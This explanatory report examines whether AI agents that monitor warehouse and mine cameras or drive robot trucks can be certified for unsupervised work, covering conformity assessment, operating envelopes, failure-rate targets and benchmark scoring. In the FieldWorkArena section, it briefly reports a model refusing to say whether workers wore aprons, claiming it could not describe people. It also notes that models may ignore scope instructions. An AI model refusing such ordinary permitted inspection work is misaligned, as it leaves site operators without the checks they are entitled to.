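# Whether AI agents can be certified for autonomous operational work

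## AI agents at work sites and what a certificate says about them

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools or a machine body. Companies and research groups are trying out agents in warehouses, factories and mines to monitor camera feeds, inspect equipment or drive robots. Many use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video along with text and responds in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output robot movements.

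A person often still supervises the agent, to confirm what it reports or to stop it when it goes wrong. Employers would save much of that labour if the agent could work unsupervised, with no one approving its actions beforehand or watching them as they happen. Certification is one way to justify removing the supervision. A body other than the maker states in writing that a product, a process or an organisation meets stated requirements. How well a certificate justifies unsupervised work depends on which of those the body assessed and on what happens when the agent fails.

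### From a camera frame to a report

Automated safety monitoring started with object detectors, neural networks that draw a box around every person, helmet or vehicle in a picture. *MonitorVLM* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two later approaches. One uses models that score how well a picture matches a phrase. The other uses vision-language models (VLMs), which process the picture together with the regulations and describe the violation in writing.

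An object detector alone cannot determine whether most safety rules have been broken. Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, requires everyone except the operator to keep clear of a working forklift (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, *LogiScope-VQA*, 2026). Where no boundary lights mark a warning zone, they must stay at least 2 metres from the front and rear and 1 metre from the sides. Boxes drawn around a forklift and a person do not show whether the person was too close or was the driver climbing down.

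A VLM handles the picture and the rule in one computation. A vision encoder cuts the frame into small patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the model can process. The words of the rule also become tokens. The model relates all the tokens to one another and computes a probability for each possible next token of the answer. A chatbot repeats this for each token until the answer is complete.

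A working agent needs more than the model. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MonitorVLM-v2*, describe one that ran for four months on ten cameras in an underground mine:

1. A small detector checks one frame a second from each camera for people. The software discards every frame without a person.
2. For each remaining scene, the software takes three frames from a three-second window and passes them to the VLM with a list of 35 numbered safety rules.
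3. The VLM outputs a single token, either the number of a violated rule or a code for "no violation". The software blocks every other output, so the result is a probability for each of 36 answers, and the highest one wins.
4. From those probabilities *p* the software computes the Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Below a threshold of 0.001 an inspector sees only the top answer; otherwise the inspector sees the top three.
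5. The inspector confirms or corrects the answer, and only then does it enter the record.

With natural logarithms, the threshold requires roughly 99.99 per cent of the probability to be on one answer. To save time, the model outputs a single token, which cut processing from several seconds per scene to under half a second but made it on average 4.66 percentage points less accurate than models that wrote out their reasoning. During training, the group reshuffled the rule numbers at the start of each pass through the data so that the model could not memorise that a certain number means a missing helmet.

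The weak point in this chain may be the detector in step 1. If it misses a worker half hidden by machinery, the VLM never receives the scene.

### From the same input to movement

A VLA starts the same way but outputs motor commands. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into perception, "brain" and action. Perception turns camera images and a written instruction into tokens and adds the robot's state, which for a robot arm means joint positions, speeds and how far the gripper is open. The brain combines all this into a plan or an intended action. In most recent systems, it is a VLM pretrained on internet-scale data.

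Designers have two main ways to make a model output actions. They can divide each continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, into bins and give each bin its own token, so the model produces movements the same way it produces words. Or they can attach a component that outputs continuous values, typically by starting from random numbers and refining them over several passes into a smooth path. The second method gives finer control but is harder to train.

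Many VLAs also produce movements in chunks of several steps, because computing each step separately is slow. A truck travelling at 1.5 metres a second covers 1.5 metres during a one-second chunk, using images from before the chunk began, unless another part of the machine interrupts it. Engineers therefore put a safety function beneath the VLA, which is a part of the control system whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. The usual example is a protective stop triggered by a laser scanner.

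### Two agents that fail differently

A camera agent in a warehouse could monitor fixed cameras for forklifts that pass too close to people on foot and file an incident report each time. A safety manager would read the reports and move a crossing or retrain a driver. In the same building, a robot truck could carry goods through aisles where people walk, with a vision-language-action model (VLA) choosing its path and speed. Amazon already runs a similar robot, Proteus, which TechTarget's *Smarter robots* describes as moving heavy carts of orders around employees in open areas.

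The camera agent takes no physical action. It mostly fails by omitting a hazard or reporting one that did not occur, and it can do both at once. *iSafetyBench* (Abdullah, Rawat and Vyas, 2025) includes a forklift clip for which annotators listed three events: someone operating the forklift incorrectly, an unsafe heavy load, and a person escaping from danger. The model reported the load, left out the other two events, and added a person walking on a moving conveyor belt, which is a hallucination, meaning output that the video does not support.

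Omissions are the harder error to count because they leave no record. In the mine trial, inspectors confirmed 89 violations that the agent had flagged, while the ordinary manual watch found 32. The comparison somewhat favors the agent, which ran 24 hours a day while the manual watch ran 18. The manual watch also caught seven violations that the agent missed, bringing the combined total to 96. That total excludes any violations both missed, so the agent's true miss rate, the share of real hazards it did not report, remains unknown.

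The robot truck typically fails by moving in a harmful way. It may turn into an aisle as someone steps out of it, or brake so late that the load slides off. The harm can follow within a second or two, with no safety manager to notice a problem first.

Vision-language models (VLMs) can also monitor robots. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three general-purpose VLMs as safety monitors in three robotic case studies and found that they can generate warnings before unsafe events. The evaluation was offline, and connecting the warnings to a robot's conventional safety mechanisms is still future work, so the warnings cannot yet stop the robot.

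### Where the person stands

Engineers have graded human supervision for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines, and from there to the well-known levels of driving automation. For agents at a work site, four arrangements matter most:

- A person approves each action before it takes effect. The mine agent works like this, since an inspector confirms every prediction however certain the model is. With the truck, a person could approve a route but hardly every correction of the steering.
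- A person watches and can stop the agent. This suits the truck, if the person is close enough and quick enough. For the camera agent it would mean sitting in front of the same cameras, which saves nobody any time.
- A person reviews the work afterwards. Reports are easy to check later. To find missed hazards, though, the reviewer has to sample footage for which the agent filed no report. With the truck, the review comes after the collision.
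- No person does any of these things.

Both of the last two count as unsupervised operation.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs all the work. An approver steps in only for blockers and consequential actions, and an observer can only read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch. The observer role is too broad for a work site because it covers both someone ready to use the off-switch and someone who reads the log a week later.

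Their more useful claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. The same vision-language model can file reports directly or send each one to an inspector first. They also warn that a disengaged user may rubber-stamp whatever comes up. If an inspector clicks "confirm" without looking at the footage, the agent has much the same freedom as it would with no inspector, but the paperwork still shows a human check.

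### Scores, audits, certificates and permissions

People use "certified" loosely for several largely unrelated things. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, uses "conformity assessment" as the umbrella term and defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, and an assessor must have one to assess against.

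A benchmark score can rank models and people, but it comes with no pass mark for working alone. Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models on 10,274 questions about warehouse images and videos. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.71, compared with 0.95 for a senior logistics specialist and 0.73 for students with no training in logistics. A high score can also overstate a model's ability. On questions about the correct operation of equipment, GPT-5.5 scored 0.81, but a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer scored 0.80.

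In an audit, the auditor gathers information about a product, process or management system and evaluates how far it meets existing requirements. The auditor can be the maker, a customer or an independent body. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a consultant who acts on the maker's behalf and under its control counts as the maker.

*What is certification?* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), quotes the definition "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. *Certification and accreditation*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists certificates for products and services, for management systems and for persons. Buyers of AI agents most need to distinguish the first two. A product certificate concerns the product itself, such as one model of robot truck. A management-system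 certificate, such as one for quality management under ISO 9001, concerns the way an organisation runs its work, so a developer could hold a valid one and still sell a camera agent that fails to detect half the forklifts.

Legal permission is a separate matter and does not always involve a certifier. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by area of use assess conformity through their own internal control. For AI in products that existing EU product law covers, the provider follows the procedure in that law, which may require a notified body. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* defines a notified body as a conformity assessment body notified under the Act and other relevant EU product legislation. These rules come from the Act's original text, and an amending law, the Digital Omnibus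 on AI, has since changed the article. Under either version, a company can lawfully sell some high-risk systems that no outsider has examined, and a voluntary certificate does not by itself make a sale lawful.

### Who checks the certifier, and what the certificate covers

A certificate is reliable only if the certifier is competent, so other bodies assess certifiers in a process called accreditation. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* quotes the ISO/IEC definition, under which accreditation demonstrates a body's competence, impartiality and consistent operation in "specific conformity assessment activities". Accreditation to certify quality management therefore does not show that a body can measure how often a camera agent misses a forklift.

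According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, the accreditor is usually the national accreditation body of the country where the certifier issues the certificate, but a certifier may operate without accreditation. ISO writes standards and issues no certificates. Accreditors evaluate one another, and since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has run the worldwide arrangement under which they recognise each other's work (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026).

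Even a sound certificate from an accredited body covers only a stated version of the product in a stated use, because the evidence behind it comes from that version in that use. A version can quickly go out of date. Before the mine agent's trial, its developers added 500 newly checked examples to its training data in each of four rounds, and accuracy rose from 69.84 to 77.21 per cent. Test results for the earlier model no longer described the later one, and another update could as easily make the agent worse at applying a particular rule.

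Similarly, under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a high-risk system counts as new and needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes, or if its software architecture changes in a way that may affect compliance. Article 43 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider fixed and documented the changes in advance.

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate made for agents. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an argument that its autonomy does not exceed a certain level. The body would run its own private tests and certify that maximum level for a stated model, set of prompts, set of tools and environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. The certificate would show how much the agent does without asking, but not how often it is right, which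 is the more pressing question for the warehouse.

A useful certificate for the camera agent would therefore have to specify its operating envelope, meaning the tasks, places, conditions and permissions it is certified for. These would include the specific cameras, the forklift rule, the model version, and the fact that no inspector confirms the reports. The certificate would also have to name the certifier and what it is accredited for, and be based on tests that count both missed hazards and false reports. A certificate for the robot truck would need the same details, but its tests would count harmful movements instead of missed hazards.

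## Describing the job and setting the failure rate it can bear

A failure rate applies to a particular job under particular conditions. A camera agent that misses one forklift hazard in ten by day may miss half of them at night, so whoever sets the limit must first decide whether the job includes night work. The written description of the job and its conditions is the agent's operating envelope. An operator can use it to list what might go wrong and decide how often each failure would be tolerable.

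### Writing the operating envelope

Developers of self-driving vehicles already write such descriptions, which they call operational design domains. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the operational domain as the physical surroundings a vehicle moves through, including terrain, roads, weather and traffic, and the operational design domain as the part of those surroundings in which engineers designed the vehicle to operate safely. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) sorts the conditions into static ones, such as road geometry and signs, and dynamic ones, such as weather, light and other traffic. BSI (2025), the British standards body, publishes guidance on applying it.

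Ordinary language can leave these descriptions ambiguous. Someone deciding at dusk whether to switch the agent off can use a light meter to check whether the floor gets 150 lux, but has no clear way to tell whether the lighting is still "normal."

For a warehouse, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025) is a closer fit. It covers lighting, emissions from other sensors, temperature, humidity, electrical interference, air quality, ground surface and boundaries. These include details that are easy to forget, such as cardboard dust on the floor, clear glass walls and the drop at the edge of a loading dock. If conditions differ between areas or change between runs, the tester should fill in a separate form for each set. ASTM wrote the practice for recording test conditions, so the operator has to add the limits for a particular robot.

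The job description needs further entries for agents that follow written instructions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, add social limits such as privacy, and rules about who may authorise what. They also propose an "autonomy envelope" that sets the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and the longest the agent may work before a checkpoint. All three can change with the surroundings. In their hypothetical example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that part of the plan. The robot may use a dim corridor only below a speed limit.

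For the two running examples, an envelope might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| | Camera agent | Robot truck |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Report forklifts that pass too close to people on foot | Carry loads of up to 500 kg from the loading bay to packing |
| Places | Cameras 1 to 12, at their present height and angle | Aisles A to F, with no slope above 3 per cent |
| Lighting and surfaces | At least 150 lux at floor level, clean lenses | At least 150 lux, dry floor |
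| Traffic | Up to three forklifts and ten people in view | Staff on foot and forklifts, no visitors |
| Permitted actions | File a report, or send a clip to a person | Choose a path, and a speed up to 1.5 metres a second |
| Hands over when | The view is blocked or dark, or the model's top answer has a low probability | It loses its position, the load shifts, or something blocks the aisle for a minute |

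The truck's envelope should also include the traffic rules. According to *Assured autonomy* (2025), the design work in robotised warehouses goes into zones, priority rules, congestion management and ways to resolve conflicts without deadlock, and managers do not route individual robots. A collision rate measured while forklifts give way to the truck may not hold once the truck must give way to them.

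*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents in high-stakes work ask for clarification or abstain rather than risk a confident error. But a model can be both confident and wrong, and then its own probability will not trigger a handover. Some of the conditions for a handover should therefore come from outside the model, such as a light sensor or a check that the camera has not moved. The truck also has to stop before the handover, and a person has to be available to take over.

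Permissions raise a similar enforcement problem. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests agents whose scope is set only by instructions, which give a role, allowed and forbidden tasks, and a fallback reply for anything else. A model may ignore such instructions, but the camera agent cannot delete footage if the developer never connects it to a tool for doing so, whatever its prompt contains.

### A formal envelope and a proposed certificate

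Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an envelope precisely enough for software to check. They wrote it for office agents in banking, insurance and healthcare. The envelope of an agent *A* is a tuple, an ordered list of five elements:

*E*(*A*) = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

- Π is the set of actions the agent may take. For the camera agent, these are filing a report and passing a clip to a person.
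- Σ is the set of subject areas in which it may reason, here forklift traffic.
- Φ contains the safety properties that must hold in every run, such as "never report without attaching the clip".
- Γ contains the outside rules that bind its decisions, such as workplace-safety and privacy law.
- Λ is the level of autonomy. At L0 a person approves every action, and at L1 a person approves the plan. At L2 the agent acts within its limits and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. At L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards.

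A recorded run complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action is in Π, the subject is in Σ, and all the properties in Φ and rules in Γ hold. This test leaves out Λ, so an L2 agent could skip an escalation and still pass unless the developer also wrote the duty to escalate into Φ. The tuple also has no obvious place for lighting, floors or traffic, so an envelope for warehouse work would need the kind of physical conditions that Bensalem and colleagues list.

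The proposed Trust Certificate contains the envelope, the test scenarios and their results, a verdict, the date and a cryptographic signature. The signature ties the certificate to one version of the code, the model and the ontology, so changing any of these invalidates the certificate. The ontology is a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules, and the test scenarios come from it. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its scenarios is "approved". An agent that passes between 80 and 95 per cent is "conditional", and an authorised person must review it before deployment. A software gate blocks any agent that passes less than 80 per cent.

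Tuan and Sanyal tested only part of this. In their main pilot, they generated 1,800 scenarios using four methods and counted how many of 125 regulatory requirements each method's scenarios covered. Scenarios generated from the ontology covered 48.3 per cent, while the certificate is supposed to require 95 per cent. A method that combines invented user types with kinds of situation covered 33.1 per cent. The ontology method's lead over the two other prompting methods was not statistically significant after correction. Its scenarios also exposed only 40 per cent of the faults planted in agents, the lowest share of the four methods, although that result varied with the model that wrote the scenarios.

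No agent in the pilot reached the 95 per cent pass mark, and the deployment gate is still a design. The authors call the thresholds illustrative and have not calibrated them against real incidents. The paper discloses that the same Claude model wrote and judged the main pilot's scenarios, and that Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The paper offers a usable template for an envelope, but no evidence yet that an approved agent will have few accidents.

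The verdict also depends on the overall pass rate, a flaw that more testing would not fix. If 40 of 1,000 scenarios show a real hazard, an agent that fails all 40 and passes everything else scores 96 per cent and gets approval. Someone has to decide beforehand which failures matter most.

### What can go wrong, and who would notice

Engineers make that decision with a hazard analysis. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), examines each action by which one part of a system controls another. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can be unsafe: it is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The analyst then looks for events that could lead to each unsafe action.

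The camera agent's main action is to file a report, and the truck's actions are to steer, drive and brake. Working through part of the checklist gives entries like these:

| What goes wrong | How badly | How often the situation arises | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera agent files no report of a near miss | A dangerous crossing stays as it is, and a later collision could kill | At every near miss | Nobody, unless someone reviews unreported footage |
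| Camera agent reports a near miss that did not happen | Wasted checking, or a driver wrongly blamed | Possible in any harmless clip | The manager, on opening the clip |
| Reports from one camera stop after someone knocks it | Every hazard in that view goes unreported | Whenever staff clean or move racks | Perhaps nobody, since a quiet week is good news |
| Truck fails to brake for a person | Crushing, possibly death | Many times an hour in a shared aisle | Everyone nearby, too late |
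| Truck brakes hard for a person who is not there | The load slides, or a forklift runs into the back | Possible anywhere on the route | Staff nearby |
| Truck turns before a forklift has cleared the junction | Collision | At every shared junction | The forklift driver |

The last column matters most for the camera agent, because an operator who waits for complaints will conclude that it works well. Tuan and Sanyal describe a similarly silent failure at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers in shadow operation, running on live data without anyone acting on its decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names.

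For robots that take spoken or written orders, the analysis can run again before each task. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) has a language model examine every command at three levels (the task, the environment and the user) for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational and consequential. The operational check covers whether the task would take the robot outside its safe operating envelope in current conditions. For example, a normally safe order to cross aisle C becomes unsafe if someone spills oil there. The user level matters in a warehouse too, because a worker on crutches cannot move aside quickly.

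### One day of camera clips

Suppose the camera agent examines 10,000 clips a day, of which 20 show a real hazard. Its recall, the share of real hazards it reports, is 0.90. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless clips it reports as hazards, is 0.05.

It finds 20 × 0.90 = 18 hazards and misses 2. It also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of the other 9,980 clips, which are harmless, adding 499 false alarms. The safety manager receives 517 reports, of which 18 (about 3.5 per cent) are real.

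This surprises people because a 5 per cent error rate sounds small. But harmless clips outnumber hazards by 499 to 1, so a small share of them swamps nearly all of the hazards. The proportion of hazards among all clips is called the base rate. Writing it as *b*, the recall as *R* and the false-alarm rate as *F*, the share of alarms that are real is

*Rb* / (*Rb* + *F*(1 − *b*)).

With *b* = 0.002, this gives the 3.5 per cent above. On a test set in which half the clips show hazards, 95 per cent of the same agent's alarms would be real. A developer could honestly quote that figure, but the warehouse could learn almost nothing from it about its own reports.

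Accuracy, the share of all clips the agent gets right, is worse still as a guide. Compare the agent with a stricter setting that raises fewer alarms, and with a broken agent that never reports anything:

| | Hazards found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.90, false-alarm rate 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 499 | 3.5% | 95.0% |
| Recall 0.80, false-alarm rate 0.01 | 16 | 4 | 100 | 14% | 99.0% |
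| Never reports | 0 | 20 | 0 | none raised | 99.8% |

The broken agent has the highest accuracy because missed hazards and false alarms count as one error each, and hazards are so rare that missing all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The target for a camera agent therefore needs at least two numbers, one for misses and one for false alarms, and the operator should state the base rate of hazards alongside them.

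### Parity with the people who do the job now

One way to set those numbers is to require the agent to do at least as well as the people it would replace. This standard is easy to explain to a workforce, and it compares the agent with fallible people rather than a perfect observer. It also avoids putting a price on an injury.

But the existing standard may be poor. An agent that only matched the manual watch in the mine trial would miss two-thirds of the known violations, although that watch ran for fewer hours than the trial's agent. The operator also has to measure the human miss rate, which few workplaces know. People's scores on questions about pictures are a weak substitute for their performance seven hours into a shift. Equal average miss rates can also carry different risks, because tired people miss hazards here and there, while an agent may miss every hazard involving a particular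 type of forklift.

For the truck, the natural comparison is the accident record of human drivers. But serious accidents are rare enough at one site that a few years without one are weak evidence of safety. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), the German accident insurers' guide, lets designers lower the required reliability of a machine's safety functions by one level if comparable machines have had few and minor accidents. Those machines must have identical risks and safeguards and the same operating concept, and the new machine's level must not fall below theirs. A low accident count does not show that the existing protection was more than the job needed. A truck steered by a new VLA is also unlikely to have a comparable machine.

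### The cost of each error

A second approach is to assign a cost to each type of error and choose the setting with the lowest total cost. For the camera agent, the daily cost is the number of misses times the cost of a miss, plus the number of false alarms times the cost of a false alarm.

If checking a report takes two minutes, checking 517 reports takes just over 17 hours a day. The stricter setting in the table avoids 399 false alarms, or about 13.3 hours of checking, but misses two more hazards. The looser setting is therefore worth using only if catching one extra near miss justifies about 6.7 hours of a person's time. Many safety managers would say it does if a forklift almost hit someone, but not if it passed 10 centimetres closer than permitted. This is a good reason to set separate targets for serious and minor hazards.

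The calculation can also start from the staff available. If the manager can check 60 reports a day and the agent finds 18 real hazards, at most 42 reports can be false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can be no higher than about 0.4 per cent, instead of 5.

The main objection is that the company pays for the checking while the worker suffers the injury, so a company that alone sets a price on each has a reason to set the price of an injury low. False alarms may also do more harm than the checking time suggests. Someone who has opened 28 empty clips for each real hazard may start to dismiss reports unread, and so also miss hazards the agent did find.

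### The bands of functional safety

Machine builders use a third method, functional safety, which is the discipline of making safety functions, such as a protective stop, reliable enough for the risk they control. ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association, sets out the failure-rate bands in EN ISO 13849, which run from performance level a to e. Level d means an average of at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, and corresponds to safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) in a related standard, EN 62061. Level e means an average below 10⁻⁷.

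At a rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, one machine running around the clock would have one about every 114 years. A fleet of 50 would have one about every 2.3 years, or every 23 years at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A dangerous failure here means that the safety function would not work when needed, so it injures someone only if a person is in the way at that moment.

Designers find the required level for each hazard by asking whether the injury would be serious (normally irreversible or fatal), whether people are exposed often or for long (the usual guide is more than one intervention every 15 minutes), and whether they could realistically avoid the harm. Hauke and colleagues set out these questions as a branching diagram. Any provisions in a standard for the particular type of machine take precedence.

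For the truck, the first two answers are yes, and the third depends on speed. In a scoring table that ZVEI took from the draft of the revised standard, a hazard moving faster than about 1 metre a second counts as impossible to escape. At 1.5 metres a second, the truck's protective stop would therefore need level e. If the operator limits the truck to 1 metre a second and people can see it coming and step aside, level d may be enough. The operator can change the target by changing the envelope, and slowing the truck may cost far less than making its stop more reliable.

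The bands are public and familiar to engineers and inspectors, and they tie the target to the severity of the harm. But they suit parts that wear out at random. ZVEI notes that software failures have systematic causes, so the standards also set requirements for how engineers develop and check the code. If a VLA mistakes a crouching person for a box, it may do so every time someone crouches in the aisle. Its hourly failure rate then depends on how often people crouch, so a figure from one warehouse may not hold in another.

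The camera agent's two misses a day come to 0.083 an hour, about 83,000 times the upper limit of level d. To get under that limit with 20 hazards a day, the agent could miss no more than about one hazard in 830,000, and demonstrating that would take an enormous number of trials. The comparison is unfair if the agent only writes reports, because no machine depends on it to stop, but it would be fair if someone connected the agent's alarms to the forklifts' brakes and removed the other protection.

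For the truck, it makes sense to apply the band to the protective stop beneath the VLA, because the stop can use simpler and more predictable parts. The VLA still needs its own target. Every time it steers towards someone, safety depends on the stop working, and each hard stop takes time and may shift the load. The operator can set a limit on how many times per hour of driving the VLA may steer towards someone by working out what each event costs, as with the camera's false alarms.

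## Testing agents that watch cameras and report hazards

Developers usually test a camera agent on a benchmark, a fixed collection of pictures, videos and questions. Annotators write the correct answers beforehand, and developers score the agent against these answers, called the ground truth. A benchmark costs far less than waiting for near misses in a live warehouse, and developers can test every model on the same questions. But the scores depend on which scenes the benchmark contains, how much the questions hint at the answers, and how many marks a wrong answer loses.

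Two benchmarks come close to the warehouse camera agent's job because both use footage from real warehouses. Fujitsu built FieldWorkArena, and Cainiao built LogiScope-VQA.

### The tasks in FieldWorkArena

For Fujitsu's *FieldWorkArena* (2025), the company worked with Carnegie Mellon University and used images, videos and documents from its own factories and warehouses. It later added retail scenes. The developers interviewed site workers and managers to find out which tasks mattered, and ended up with 886 tasks in three groups:

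- **Perception (711 tasks).** The agent answers a question about a document, an image or a video. One question is how many times a moving forklift came within 2 metres of a worker.
- **Decision-making (121 tasks).** The agent combines findings from several files or writes incident reports. In one task it checks three assembly videos and opens a numbered report for each in which the operator did not tighten four screws properly.
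- **Combination (54 tasks).** The agent has to break a broad request into steps. For example, it reads a procedure for wearing gloves, compares it with a picture of a worker, and writes a report that also draws on the results of an earlier task.

The forklift question is almost exactly what the warehouse camera agent would have to answer all day.

At each step, the agent chooses one of four actions: analyse an image, analyse a video, message the user, or wait. In the published tests, the same vision-language model chose the actions and carried out the analysis, so the agent was little more than a model calling itself. The developers accept that four actions are too few for a rigorous comparison of agents that plan differently. For the reporting tasks, Fujitsu connects the agent to ServiceNow, a commercial ticketing system, which is close to how a site would receive its reports.

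### From an answer to a score

Software cannot mark a sentence about a worker holding a box by matching letters, as it can a multiple-choice answer, so FieldWorkArena uses GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o receives the question, the ground truth and the agent's answer, and classifies the answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A correct or partially correct answer earns a correctness mark *S*c of 1, and an incorrect one earns 0.

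Answers that contain a measurement also get a numerical mark *S*n. The final score is

*S* = α*S*c + (1 − α)*S*n,

with α = 0.5 in the published tests. A count earns 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Distances and times earn marks in steps:

| Numerical mark | Error in a distance, as a share of the true distance | Error in a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | up to 10% | up to 1 second |
| 0.8 | up to 20% | up to 5 seconds |
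| 0.6 | up to 30% | up to 10 seconds |
| 0.4 | up to 40% | up to 30 seconds |
| 0.2 | up to 50% | up to 60 seconds |
| 0 | more than 50% | more than 60 seconds |

In one published example, a worker cleans a coffee machine from 12 seconds into a video until 2 minutes 35 seconds. The model's answer was 10 seconds to 2 minutes 36 seconds. The start time is off by 2 seconds, which scores 0.8, and the end time is off by 1 second, which scores 1.0, for an average of 0.9. The final score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, which matches the developers' figure.

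The same arithmetic works badly for a safety limit. Suppose a forklift passes 1.8 metres from a worker and the agent estimates 2.25 metres. The error is 0.45 / 1.8 = 25 per cent, which earns 0.6, and if the judge accepts the answer as partially correct, the final score is 0.8. But if the site requires at least 2 metres, the forklift was too close and the agent would not report it. An estimate of 1.35 metres is also 25 per cent out and earns the same mark, but the agent would correctly report the violation. With an estimate of 2.05 metres, the agent would get a final score of 0.9 and still miss the violation.

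A safety test should therefore score whether the agent correctly judged if the distance was above or below the limit. FieldWorkArena includes such questions, for example whether a cart and a person were less than 1 metre apart, but the published averages mix them with questions whose answer is a distance in metres.

A test for unsupervised operation also has to count refusals separately from errors. Asked whether workers in a picture were wearing aprons, one model replied that it could not identify or describe people in images. It scored 0, the same as for a wrong answer. That is reasonable for ranking models, since the reply was no help. At a work site, though, an agent that abstains hands the clip to a person, who might need two minutes to check it, while an agent that wrongly reports "no violation" leaves the hazard in place.

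### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o also makes mistakes as a judge. The developers compared it with five people on about 80 perception tasks, and the scores it gave averaged 0.62, while the people's averaged 0.72. It rejected an answer that a person accepted in 16.6 per cent of cases, and accepted one that a person rejected in 0.3 per cent. These percentages probably count each person's rating separately, since 0.3 per cent of 80 tasks is less than one task. The second figure would then be about one rating in 400.

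The developers conclude that their scores somewhat understate how good the models are. That is plausible, but the check covered only perception tasks. The checked answers also scored well above 0.49, the best average any model achieved on the full set of perception tasks, so they may have been easier to mark. Statistical methods can correct a score for a judge's errors, provided the sample that people check resembles the rest of the answers.

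One of the developers' examples shows an error that this comparison may miss. The model had to extract a manual's advice about cargo on pallets. The passage recommends wrapping cargo that might collapse, but the model's answer recommended wrapping it "with a headband", and the judge gave it full marks. The developers had revised the marking so that a long answer would no longer fail against a short ground truth if it contained the required information. This stops the judge from penalising wordiness, but it can also let invented details through. An incident report that correctly describes a near miss but names the wrong vehicle could pass in the same way. General hallucination tests count such additions directly.

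### What the models scored

The developers tested five models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 scored highest overall, at 0.47, while an August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.28. The scores include partial marks, so 0.47 does not mean that GPT-5.2 got 47 per cent of the tasks right.

The perception tasks show where the newer model improved:

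| Perception task | Number of tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract information from a document | 26 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Recognise objects, clothing or actions in an image | 98 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Recognise objects, clothing or actions in a video | 252 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Judge distances in an image | 94 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Judge distances over time in a video | 121 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
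| Say when something happens in a video | 120 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

In the 16 months between the two OpenAI versions, scores for judging distances in images and for timing events more than tripled. The score for recognizing things in images rose by only 0.06, although that category includes some of the simplest questions for a safety monitor, such as whether anyone is working without a safety vest. Some of the low scores may come from refusals to describe people, which a site manager would need to fix differently from recognition errors.

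GPT-5.2 scored 0.61 on decision-making tasks, higher than its perception score. The developers suggest that stronger reasoning can make up for imperfect perception. Another possible explanation is that some tasks contain no violation to find. In the screwdriver task, none of the three videos contained a violation, and the model earned full marks by reporting that everything complied. A model that had noticed nothing could have given the same answer. A reader cannot tell how much of the 0.61 reflects correct observation without knowing how many of the 121 tasks have "no violation" as the correct answer.

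No model scored above 0.13 on the combination tasks. The developers attribute the low scores more to the simple agent than to the models, and they expect agents with a proper planning function to do better. Errors also compound in tasks like these. If a task took three independent steps and the agent got each one right half the time, it would complete one task in eight without an error. Filing a correct report about a near miss takes at least as many steps, because the agent must find the forklift and the person, judge the distance between them, and apply the rule.

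### Frames the model never receives

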